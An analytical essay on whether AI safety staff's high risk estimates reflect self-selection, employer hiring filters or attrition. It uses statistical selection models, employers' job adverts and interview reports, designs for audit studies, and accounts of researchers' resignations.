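### Dividing the tilt between applicants and employers

Getting into a survey of safety staff requires applying for a job, getting it and staying in it. If each step has its own tilt, the chance of passing all three is proportional to:

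exp(b₁x) × exp(b₂x) × exp(b₃x) = exp( (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)x )

The staff's median depends only on the sum of the three tilts, and their spread doesn't depend on the tilts. If the starting group is known, a survey of staff is therefore enough to calculate the sum, but not any of the individual tilts.

The table gives four histories. Each figure is the chance that someone who puts the risk at 30% passes that step, divided by the chance for someone who puts it at 3%.

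| History | Applying | Being hired | Staying | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-selection | 4.9 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Half self-selection, half hiring | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Half self-selection, half leaving | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Employers prefer optimists | 10.8 | 0.45 | 1 | 4.9 |

All four histories produce a median of 25% and a standard deviation of 1.35. In the second, employers are more than twice as likely to hire a worried applicant as an equally able optimist. In the fourth, employers favour optimists by the same factor, but so few optimists apply that the staff look the same as in the second. Surveying more people would not help tell the histories apart, because all four would produce the same answers.

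A fifth history involves no selection. If people joined at random and everyone's estimated odds of catastrophe then tripled on the job, the median would again be 25%, with the same spread. Tripling the odds adds 1.10 to everyone's log-odds.

### A quiz that works like a tilt

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of an accidental filter's effect. Suppose a safety team tests applicants on concepts such as instrumental convergence and accepts only the top tenth, which is a hard cut-off on knowledge rather than on risk estimates.

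Field found a correlation of 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and being concerned about catastrophic risks. If knowledge follows a bell curve, the most knowledgeable tenth are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their concern about risk would be 0.23 × 1.75, or 0.40, standard deviations above average. With a standard deviation of 1.35, that is 0.54 units of log-odds, enough to move the group's median estimate from 10% to about 16%. This shift is half the distance between AI researchers and the summit's attendees.

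The spread would fall by only about 2%, because knowledge of the concept accounts for little of the variation in concern. A strict test of something loosely related to risk estimates therefore has an effect similar to weak selection on the estimates themselves. The calculation applies a correlation from a five-point scale to probabilities, so the 16% is only a rough guide. It also assumes that applicants resemble Field's respondents, but real applicants have probably read much more about AI risk.

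Selecting applicants by when they expect AGI could work the same way. Among the summit's attendees, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25 between the date and the estimate. A team that preferred applicants with short timelines, perhaps because its projects would be useful only if AGI came soon, would raise its average risk estimate even if it never asked applicants about catastrophe.

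### What changes with the researchers' real spread

The standard deviation of 1.35 came from safety leaders' estimates, and using it for AI researchers assumes that selection has not already changed the spread. Hanania cites quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the AI researchers. In log-odds, the middle half of their estimates spans 3.5 units, almost twice the 1.8 units at the summit.

A bell curve with a middle half that wide has a standard deviation of 2.6. The shift in the median is b times σ², so with a larger starting spread, a smaller tilt moves it just as far. The total b falls to 0.16, and the factor falls from five to 1.5. But in this version safety leaders would also have a standard deviation of 2.6, which is clearly wrong.

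The researchers' answers, however, are lopsided. The lower quartile is 2.4 units below the median, but the upper quartile is only 1.1 units above it. At the summit, the upper quartile is also 1.1 units above the median, but the lower quartile is only 0.7 units below it, so all the narrowing is on the optimists' side.

A tilt could cause some of this. It leaves the spread unchanged only when the starting group follows a bell curve, and in a group with a long tail of very low estimates it thins out the tail. For a rough check, we can treat everyone in each quarter of the AI researchers as giving one typical estimate, say 0.5%, 4%, 13% and 50%. A tilt with b at 0.35 would raise the top quarter's share from 25% to 50%, the share needed to match the summit's median. The other quarters' shares would be 26%, 16% and 8%, from the highest estimate to the lowest. Someone at 30% would then be about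 2.5 times as likely to get through the filter as someone at 3%.

This comes closer to the summit's results than either bell curve, but it still predicts too many very low estimates. An 8% share for the lowest block implies four or five attendees with estimates of 1% or less. If that share were right, the chance of seeing none, as happened, would be just under 1%. Rounding is a poor explanation, because someone who believes 0.5% is unlikely to write 5%.

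The published figures suggest a gradual tilt toward higher risk estimates, plus a stronger filter against the very lowest ones. Self-selection is the simplest candidate explanation for that stronger filter, since people who think the job is pointless would seldom apply.

One reader of the summit's results complained that they greatly understate disagreement about extinction, citing the 2022 forecasting tournament. There, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) ran from about one in a million to 37%, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 in log-odds. Safety employers do not recruit from superforecasters in general, but the figure shows how much the answer depends on who is in the starting group.

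### Other limits of the tilt model

The result also depends on the starting and finishing medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% among 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round of the AI researchers' survey. Some people at the summit were probably hired when that figure was current. The summit's question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, so the median for AI alone may be lower than 25%. The table shows the results with different inputs.

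| Starting group | Median after selection | Total b | Advantage of 30% over 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 10%, bell curve, standard deviation 1.35 | 25% | 0.60 | 4.9 |
| Median 5%, bell curve, standard deviation 1.35 | 25% | 1.01 | 14 |
| Median 10%, bell curve, standard deviation 1.35 | 20% | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| Median 10%, bell curve, standard deviation 2.6 | 25% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Four blocks based on the real quartiles | 25% | 0.35 | 2.5 |

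The factor of five therefore illustrates how much screening a wide spread can conceal, but it is not an estimate of how much screening has happened.

Another problem is that exp(bx) rises without limit, but nobody can have more than a 100% chance of passing a step. This hardly matters when few people pass. If 2% of qualified people with an estimate of 25% end up in the field and b is 0.60, the formula doesn't reach 100% until the estimate is above 99%. The limit matters more for staying in a job, because most employees stay in any given year. If 90% of those at 25% stay, the formula would make someone at 50% nearly twice as likely to stay, which is impossible. The tilt therefore has to flatten out, and selection through leaving works mainly by losing more of the people with low estimates.

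The formula also can't handle certainty. An estimate of exactly 0 has no finite log-odds, so the reader who cited the tournament had to leave out seven people who gave that answer. A tilt of any strength would exclude them completely.

### Heckman's correction for selected samples

Economists have a standard method for handling samples that people select themselves into. James Heckman developed it in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) and used it to re-estimate his own model of women's labour supply.

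The typical problem is working out what determines women's wages when wages are known only for women with jobs. Women who could earn little are more likely to stay out of paid work, so the women in the data don't represent all women, and an ordinary regression gives misleading answers. Heckman treated the bias as the result of a missing variable and estimated that variable.

An economist using this method first estimates each woman's chance of having a job from facts known about all the women, such as age and number of children. That chance gives a value of λ, the same ratio of height to area that appears in the formula for the cut-off. λ measures how unusual someone must be, in ways the data do not record, to be in the sample. The economist then adds λ to the wage regression as an extra variable, so the other coefficients no longer include the effect of selection.

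An outside group that compared the risk estimates and interview scores of everyone who applied to a safety team could miss interviewers' prejudice against low estimates. Optimists who apply are probably unusual. They may love the research for its own sake, or be so good at it that a friend on the team persuaded them to apply. Their talent could raise their scores by as much as the interviewers' prejudice lowered them. The group would then find that optimists scored as well as everyone else, and might conclude that interviewers did not mind low estimates.

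Heckman's method could in principle separate the two effects, but it requires information about people who did not apply, including their risk estimates. It also requires something that changes a person's chance of applying without affecting how interviewers treat them. For example, an employer could email its job advertisement to a randomly chosen half of a list of qualified people. Those who received it would apply more often, and the interviewers would not know who had received it. Membership in a university AI safety group would not work, because it makes people more likely to apply but may also impress the interviewers.

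Without such a factor, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unmeasured differences follow a bell curve. λ is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the regression can barely separate its effect from those of the variables already included. Using the method on hiring decisions instead of interview scores would require a variant for yes-or-no outcomes, which would also need an outside factor.

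The existing surveys can't support even the first step, because they contain only people who got through.

### How far a wide spread should change a reader's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is. A reader multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

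In Bensinger's survey of 44 people, at least one gave an answer of 2% or less. If there is no cut-off and estimates follow the curve fitted to the summit, the chance of this is about 58%. If every employer has a cut-off at 5%, such an answer requires an exception, such as someone hired long ago or someone who misread the question. If the chance of an exception is 5%, which is a guess, then the survey result is about 12 times as likely with no cut-off as with a universal one (58/5). That would lower a one in five chance of a universal cut-off to about 2%.

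The ratio is much smaller if the low answer might be noise. If 40% of the variance in people's answers is noise, a group whose stable estimates were all at or above 5% would still produce an answer of 2% or less about a third of the time. The ratio would then fall to 1.8, and the reader's estimate would be 12%. The larger ratio seems more appropriate here because this respondent gave two similar answers and explained them.

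No one at the summit gave an answer below 5%, which, by contrast, is evidence for a cut-off. If something had excluded all optimists, that result would be certain. Otherwise its chance is between 0.5% and 18%, depending on rounding, so it is about 6 to 200 times as likely with a cut-off as without one. But employers need not have caused the cut-off. For example, the people who drew up the guest list could have left optimists out, or optimists may never have taken an interest in the field, so little of this evidence supports a filter by employers in particular.

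If the filter is gradual, self-selection alone would produce the same distribution of answers as self-selection and employers each doing half of the filtering. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore exactly 1. A reader who gave each explanation a 50% probability before seeing the answers should still do so afterward, however wide the spread is and however many people answer.

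A different comparison gives more support to the no-filter reading. Suppose the reader knew that self-selection accounts for only half the shift and would have produced a median of about 16% by itself. The chance that at least one of 44 people would answer 2% or less would then be 89% without a hiring tilt and 58% with one. That ratio of 1.5 would lower the reader's probability of a hiring tilt from 50% to 39%. But a reader who knew that much about self-selection could compare 16% with the staff's actual median, and would learn far more about employers from that than from the spread.

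## Looking for direct evidence of how employers choose

Surveys of staff can't separate employers' choices from applicants' choices, so evidence of a hiring filter has to come from hiring itself. Employers publish adverts, application questions and advice to candidates, and applicants and staff sometimes describe interviews. This evidence is patchy, and most of the public detail concerns one company, Anthropic.

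### What employers ask for in writing

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advert online in March 2026, offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year for research on risks from powerful future systems. Besides technical experience, Anthropic wants people with some familiarity with AI safety research who "care about the impacts of AI". The advert also lists things candidates don't need, such as formal credentials. Neither list includes a view on how likely catastrophe is. Asking for familiarity with safety research could still work a little like the knowledge quiz described earlier.

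Anthropic's application form has been more personal. In February 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted its main question, "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?" The company told applicants that it valued this response highly, that great answers were often 200 to 400 words long, and that applicants should write without AI help (Willison, 2025). A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was "looking for signals on what candidates value". Someone who is frightened of AI probably finds it easier to fill 300 words convincingly than an optimist does, though an optimist could answer well by describing the diseases that reliable AI might cure.

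Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes AI as a possible source of both unprecedented risks and unprecedented benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could agree with that. Anthropic also calls its mission the final arbiter of its decisions and wants "a genuine interest in the mission" from applicants for non-technical jobs. About half its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning, so surveys of AI researchers may be a poor guide to the views of the people Anthropic could hire.

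OpenAI uses similar language for a somewhat different purpose. In a talk about recruitment, OpenAI staff said they wanted "exceptional people to align with our mission". OpenAI (2025) advises candidates to show ownership, initiative and curiosity, including about the ethical implications of their work. Its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, said at an event that OpenAI summarised in July 2025 that people want to work with "like-minded people". He meant people willing to jump into the unknown, which is more about temperament than opinion about extinction. He also described the mission as building AGI and bringing it to humanity responsibly. Someone who thinks that nobody should build AGI yet would have trouble aligning with that, so hiring for "mission alignment" might disadvantage candidates with very high risk estimates at OpenAI, whereas it would disadvantage those with low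 estimates at an organisation that campaigns to stop AGI.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in its job postings that it does research to determine "whether frontier AI models pose a significant threat to humanity" (METR, 2026). This wording leaves the answer open, so an optimist could apply in the hope of showing that they don't. On its *Careers* page, METR gives a more specific worry, the loss of human control over AI. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a METR advert from March 2026, describes the researchers METR wants by their scientific and engineering skills. But in an advert from August 2026, METR also wanted someone with "great takes on what matters for risk". A reviewer can hardly judge such takes without a view of the risk, and a worried reviewer may sincerely think that optimists have poor ones.

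The UK AI Security Institute has advertised jobs in which loss of control is one concern alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Someone who dismisses AI takeover as fantasy could still find plenty to work on there.

None of this wording sets a minimum estimate of AI risk. That is modest evidence that employers don't openly apply a strict cutoff, since announcing one would save them time. But the wording doesn't say that sceptics are welcome either, and an advert reveals little about what happens in an interview.

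### The question about Anthropic's share price

All candidates for jobs at Anthropic have a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated to conduct it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script, which may be why other applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue.

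Another candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy with worthless shares, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". It's unclear from the part of the post Axios quotes whether Anthropic rejected them. Exponent's *Anthropic Culture Guide* warns that people can pass the technical rounds and still fail on culture fit. Exponent sells interview coaching, so it has a reason to make the interview sound difficult, but its warning fits the other accounts.

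The question seems meant mainly to identify candidates who want to get rich. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. But a candidate's risk estimate could easily affect the answer. Someone who puts the risk at 40% may find it natural to give up a fortune for safety, while someone who puts it at 1% may suspect that a company that closed for safety reasons had made a mistake. Even so, the second person could sincerely answer that they would support closing if new evidence showed the danger was real.

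Nobody outside Anthropic knows how strongly the answers depend on risk estimates. In the earlier example where employers were responsible for half of the tilt, applicants who put the risk at 30% were about 2.2 times as likely to get an offer as equally able applicants who put it at 3%. For the culture interview alone to produce that difference, 88% of the first group and 40% of the second would have to pass it, for example. A single question about money seems unlikely to have so large an effect.

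The question is also too recent to explain much about the older surveys. Two former employees said that it was not part of the interview in their time, and posts on Blind from 2025 mention it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held some kind of culture interview since its first day.

### What rejected applicants can know

One anonymous applicant believes Anthropic turned them down over an opinion. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* describes a post in which the applicant recalled telling a recruiter that improvements to software tools should ideally benefit all developers, not one company. The recruiter seemed to think Anthropic was one of the few organisations taking long-term risk seriously, and the applicant felt expected to agree.

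People who expect catastrophe have more reason to want AI technology kept under control, so opinions about open source are connected with risk estimates. But the applicant was talking about software tools, and nobody has confirmed the story. Anthropic did not respond to the claims. The applicant also reported getting feedback, in which they were asked to "reflect" and perhaps get in touch again, although Anthropic says on its careers page that it can't give feedback on interviews.

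Refusals over belief would seldom come to light, partly because of the lack of feedback. An employer has nothing to gain by explaining that a candidate's estimate was too low. The candidate has to guess, and many people would rather blame an interviewer's prejudice than their own performance. *I failed my Anthropic interview*, by contrast, describes trouble that began when the candidate ran short of ideas in a 15-minute research discussion with the head of alignment. The tests also included a one-hour culture session. An optimist who did as badly in the research discussion, and then had an awkward culture interview, would have no way of telling which one mattered.

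A related problem at the smaller organisations is that questions about values can in practice test familiarity with the community. Recent interviews covered 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. Five of the seven described such questions. They mentioned which events a candidate had attended, which training programmes they had done, and whether they knew the vocabulary. One applicant had begun to present the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment with its values or about competence.

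These tests would exclude many worried people too. A civil servant with 25 years' experience who puts the risk at 50% may never have been to an effective altruism conference. The tests probably favour people with high estimates on average, since those who attend such events tend to be concerned about AI, but less strongly than if interviewers asked about risk directly.

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether their organisations should hire for "value alignment". Carla Zoe Cremer argued in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020) that a community whose members share values, methods and priorities becomes worse at noticing its own mistakes. On the other side, the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak showed in a 2005 model that organisations can rely less on bonuses and other incentives when their staff already care about the mission. A small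 non-profit that can't supervise everyone closely therefore has good reason to consider whether applicants care about its mission.

People can share a mission without sharing a risk estimate, as the range of answers at the 2026 summit showed. But an interviewer may have trouble separating the two, particularly if everyone on the team became concerned about AI risk and adopted a high estimate at the same time.

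### Optimists whom employers have hired or funded

Rohin Shah is probably the most useful named case. In 2019, while he was a doctoral student, he told AI Impacts that AI systems had about a 90% chance of being safe without extra intervention. AI Impacts described this figure as unusually large. DeepMind later hired him for its safety team, and he went on to lead its work on AGI safety. His implied risk estimate of about 10% is too high to make him an optimist by the 5% definition, but he was well known as less worried than his colleagues.

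Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, joined OpenAI to work on safety after he and Ben Edelman published a 2022 essay disputing a standard account of AI takeover. They argued that being better at long-term planning would not by itself give an AI a decisive advantage. They were disputing one route to catastrophe, which is not the same as estimating that the total risk is low.

Alex Turner had also criticised some popular arguments for AI risk before he joined DeepMind. He is better evidence that employers tolerate such criticism than that they hire optimists, though people sometimes cite him as proof of the latter. The 25% estimate he gave after leaving equals the median at the 2026 summit.

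The clearest public optimists are Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. At the time, Belrose led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Pope was a doctoral student. That year, Open Philanthropy gave Pope one of two $50,000 first prizes in its AI essay contest. His essay argued against the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow its good behaviour, as human abilities had outgrown the goals of evolution. A second-place prize went to an essay arguing that AIs are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default.

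The prizes show that the field's largest funder was willing to pay for strong arguments against worrying about AI. But a job, unlike a prize for changing the judges' minds, lasts for years and may involve hiring other people.

These cases make it very hard to believe that the whole field has a cut-off anywhere near the average estimate. They are much weaker evidence against a gradual tilt in hiring, because nobody knows how many equally able people with similar views applied and were rejected. Famous exceptions are especially weak evidence, because a safety team might hire a Harvard professor whose views it disliked and still reject an unknown graduate with the same views.

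There seems to be no documented case of a safety employer rejecting someone for a low estimate. For the reasons above, this is only weak evidence that it never happens.

### The filter could run the other way

AI companies may prefer people who are less worried about AI risk. Vojta Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical company deciding whether to do something that has a 10% chance of destroying the world. People's beliefs about the chance vary at random, and the company hires only those who think it is low enough to accept. Its staff will then sincerely support the decision, even though nobody bribed or threatened them. Kovarik thinks this could happen without anyone intending it.

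In the discussion of *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee replied that "selective hiring is very real" at the company. The employee's examples were mostly about applicants' choices, such as many people who fear extinction refusing to join OpenAI. The employee also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not treat extinction by AGI as a serious possibility. Another commenter objected that a company whose reputation puts worried people off has, in effect, filtered them out.

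That is a reasonable complaint about the company's responsibility. But the worried people never applied, so the selection happened before the interviews, and changing the interviews would not bring them in. The comments also describe OpenAI as a whole, and its safety team could have quite a different mix of views or could even select in the opposite direction.

In one documented case, government staff tried to block a candidate who was worried about AI risk. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government announced his appointment the following month anyway. The staff objected to his associations as much as to his risk estimate, but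 nobody has found an equally public dispute over an optimist.

A reader asked Kovarik's commenters whether an applicant's level of concern comes up in interviews and affects hiring decisions. Kovarik also wanted to know, and suggested that people who study discrimination might have useful methods, since they too have to detect bias that employers don't write down, without assuming that it exists.

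### How researchers tested for political bias in universities

American professors are well to the left of the public, and people have long disagreed about why. Conservatives may seldom want to become professors, or universities may turn them away. This is nearly the same problem as the one about safety researchers, and social scientists have tried at least two ways of solving it.

Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers surveyed about 800 psychologists in two rounds for *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* (2012). Only 6% called themselves conservative overall, and respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues were, much as alignment researchers misjudged one another's views in AE Studio's survey. In the second round, Inbar and Lammers asked directly how much a conservative viewpoint would influence several professional decisions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7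 (very much). For hiring, they described two equally qualified candidates, one known to be quite conservative, and asked whether the respondent would be inclined to vote for the more liberal one.

About 38% chose the midpoint or higher. The equivalent figures were about 24% for assessing a grant application, 19% for reviewing a paper and 14% for inviting someone to a symposium. Respondents who were more liberal said they were more willing to discriminate.

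Surprisingly many people admitted this, given that most would want to look fair. But the choices were hypothetical, and real employers rarely have to choose between two equal candidates. The count also includes people at the midpoint, who felt only somewhat inclined. Most of the psychologists invited didn't answer, and those with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

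Another problem is that Inbar and Lammers asked only about bias against conservatives. Nathan Honeycutt and Laura Freberg (2017) asked over 600 academics at California State University about bias in both directions and found that liberals and conservatives were each willing to discriminate against the other side. In a field where liberals do most of the hiring, equal prejudice on both sides would still mostly harm conservatives.

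Ethan Fosse, Neil Gross and Joseph Ma tested behaviour instead. For *Political Bias in the Graduate Admissions Process*, they emailed directors of graduate study at leading American departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English, posing as students who were thinking of applying. Some emails mentioned work on John McCain's presidential campaign, some mentioned work on Barack Obama's, and others did not mention politics. The researchers compared how often, how quickly and how warmly the directors replied, and how much useful information they gave. They found no clear evidence of bias against the students who had worked for McCain.

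This method doesn't rely on self-reports, but it tests a very easy step. Answering an email takes a director a few minutes, while admitting a student uses up a scarce place. McCain was also a fairly moderate Republican, and a director might have seen campaign work as a sign of energy. Gross has argued that self-selection explains most of the imbalance, because academia has a reputation as a liberal profession and young liberals are more likely to picture themselves in it.

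The two results are compatible, because psychologists could discriminate when choosing a colleague while graduate directors in other disciplines answer everyone politely. A study of AI safety should therefore look at the hiring decision itself and ask about bias in both directions. A survey could ask people who hire for safety teams which of two equally able candidates they would prefer, one who puts the risk at 2% or one who puts it at 30%. Half of the respondents could instead compare 30% with 95%. Such a survey would be cheap, and nobody appears to have done one.

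Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan (2019) developed a better version of such a survey for ordinary recruitment. They asked 72 employers to rate 40 CVs each, told them the CVs were invented, and used the ratings to match the employers with real job-seekers. The employers had a reason to answer honestly, because careless or insincere ratings would match them with unsuitable candidates. Safety employers could do the same with CVs that included a link to a blog post about the candidate's risk estimate.

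### How many fake applications a test would need

The standard test for discrimination goes further than either university study. Researchers send real employers applications from invented, equally qualified people who differ in one respect, and count the interview invitations. In AI safety, some cover letters could give a risk estimate of 30% and others 2%. All the letters need to give a number, since raising the subject at all might seem odd.

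Suppose employers would interview 20% of the worried applicants and 12% of the optimists. The number of applications needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two interview rates. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards, which allow a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.20 and 0.12, the top of the fraction is 0.16 + 0.106 and the bottom is 0.0064, so n is about 326. A slightly more exact formula gives 329.

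| Interview rates, worried applicants and optimists | Applications needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 9% | about 160 |
| 20% and 12% | about 330 |
| 5% and 3% | about 1,500 |

The first row has the 2.2-fold advantage from the earlier calculation. The last row has the same ratio as the second, but with employers interviewing far fewer people, which is closer to reality for popular jobs.

Sending one application of each kind to the same vacancy can reduce the number of applications needed, because both candidates then face the same reviewer and the same competition. With rates of 20% and 12%, about 195 pairs would be enough if employers treated both members of a pair alike 84% of the time. But each pair needs its own vacancy, and a safety non-profit may have only a few in a year. The researchers would have to combine many employers over several years, and the average result might not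 describe any of them. If one employer preferred high estimates and another preferred low ones, their preferences could cancel out in the average.

Researchers could instead send many fake applications to each vacancy. One safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post, so 660 fake ones would nearly double the number it had to read. At 30 seconds to five minutes each, the fake ones would take between five and a half and 55 hours. The organisation would lose that time without having agreed to take part, and real candidates might get less attention.

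The fakes would also be hard to make convincing. Safety researchers often know one another, and reviewers can look up papers and code. *I failed my Anthropic interview* reports that the company also asks to speak to candidates' referees. The biggest problem is that an invented person can't attend a culture interview, so the test would end before the stage where belief seems most likely to matter.

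### Sealing real applicants' estimates

The comparison suggested earlier for training fellowships would also work for employers. It would use real applicants and need no deception, and it would go roughly like this:

1. Everyone who applies gives a risk estimate on a separate form, in answer to a question with a fixed outcome and date.
2. An outside group keeps the answers. The people choosing candidates can't see them, and applicants know this.
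3. When hiring is over, the employer tells the outside group how far each applicant got.
4. The outside group publishes the share of applicants who passed each stage, by level of estimate, in groups large enough to hide individuals.

Sealing the form keeps it from becoming a belief test itself. Interviewers may still learn what candidates think from conversation or an application essay, as they normally would, and the study is meant to capture any effect of that.

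If a tenth of applicants gave estimates under 5%, and employers took 3% of them and 5% of the rest to the next stage, the study would still need about 6,700 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or ten rounds the size of the one with 670 applicants. Using each person's exact estimate, instead of dividing people into two groups, would probably reduce the number needed. A large company or training programme could collect enough applications alone, but non-profits would have to pool their data. Many of the records may already exist, since Anthropic tells candidates in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* that it uses its own AI model to analyse hiring metrics.

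A difference between the groups would not prove that employers dislike low estimates, because optimists might be less prepared on average. Comparing stages of the hiring process would help. If optimists did as well as others on a work test that reviewers marked without seeing names, but failed the culture interview more often, their beliefs would be a likely explanation. If they did worse on the work test, the employer would have to ask whether the test measured skill or familiarity with the usual arguments. Equal pass rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because, as described earlier, optimists who apply may be unusually able.

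The outside group could check whether applicants had trusted the promise of secrecy by asking them the same questions again after the decision, when they had less reason to pretend. An employer that suspected an embarrassing result could decline to take part or keep quiet afterwards. Before the first applicant filled in the form, employers would need to commit to publishing the results.

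## Following who leaves and who changes their mind

An employer could hire optimists fairly and still end up with an unusually worried staff if the optimists left sooner than their colleagues or changed their minds after joining. Testing this would require knowing how often people with different risk estimates leave, and no safety employer appears to have published such figures. Most of the evidence comes from people who resigned publicly, most of whom were worried.

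### Worried staff who resigned

The largest known loss was at OpenAI in 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned that May, complaining that safety had come second to new products. People who chose to work on AGI safety were probably more worried than most OpenAI employees, so their departures should have made the company more optimistic on average. The effect on the safety staff's own average depends on whether those who left were more worried than those who stayed, which nobody outside the company knows.

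The resignations of February 2026 are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left on 9 February. According to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, he wrote in his letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that he planned to study poetry. CNN (2026) noted that he did not give a reason for leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which someone could object to whatever they thought about extinction risk. Two co-founders of xAI left without a clear explanation.

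Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes spending months trying to prevent the deal. He had been thinking about leaving since February, partly because he might do better safety work elsewhere, but believes he would have stayed a few more months without the deal. He connects the deal to existential risk because a secure military data centre would probably have nobody trained to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. However, he is not a typical pessimist about AI, and in 2024 he published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

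Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was much more directly about extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates his announcement to a Monday, while PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates it to the Tuesday. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that racing its competitors would force it to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) confirms that he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His departure therefore didn't change the mix of views on any safety team.

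The latest prominent case is David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint about a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. If people who dislike that optimism leave and people who share it stay, OpenAI will become more optimistic. Mint also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information. An employer could also filter by belief through dismissals, but the reported reason for these had nothing to do with the researchers' risk estimates.

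Many people who leave one AI company join another. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). A survey of the whole field would still include a safety researcher who made such a move. If worried people gather at one company and less worried people at another, the companies' average risk estimates will move apart while the field's average stays the same.

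### Epoch AI and the founders of Mechanize

The best-known departure of less worried people came in April 2025, when three researchers from Epoch AI launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy. Epoch is a non-profit that studies trends in AI and forecasts its effects. One of the three, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to Fortune. Matthew Barnett had left Epoch before the announcement, and Besiroglu and Ege Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

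The founders were openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI takeover while they worked at Epoch. They seem to have left because they wanted to build something, and Epoch publicly wished them well. So optimists did leave, but there is no sign that anyone pushed them out.

It is also debatable whether Epoch was a safety employer. Some critics had assumed it was, partly because Open Philanthropy funded it and it had sought donations and staff among effective altruists. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, replied that his staff held varied views. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He still gave a 15% chance that AI would turn out bad for humans on balance, but he worried less about a violent takeover than about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. He also supported faster AI development,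 which angered some critics as much as Mechanize did.

One response was that organisations should hire people whose values were closer to their own. Another was that the critics had misunderstood what Epoch stood for. If employers followed the first suggestion, the departure of three optimists would have helped to create a hiring filter. The founders had already left when the anger came, but an optimist still working at a safety organisation might take it as a warning to keep quiet or leave.

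### Who announces a resignation

Mechanize's founders had to announce their plans because a new company needs investors and staff. Most optimists who leave have no such need to go public. Someone who decides that the risk is 1% and takes a job improving a chatbot could write a public letter saying things will probably be fine, but few reporters would cover it. Coxon's warning, by contrast, had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios.

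Other people also supply their own reasons when someone leaves without explaining why. Turner had criticised Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for staying after the Pentagon deal even though Dean had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. When Dean left that summer, Turner wrote that Dean had honoured the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the deal.

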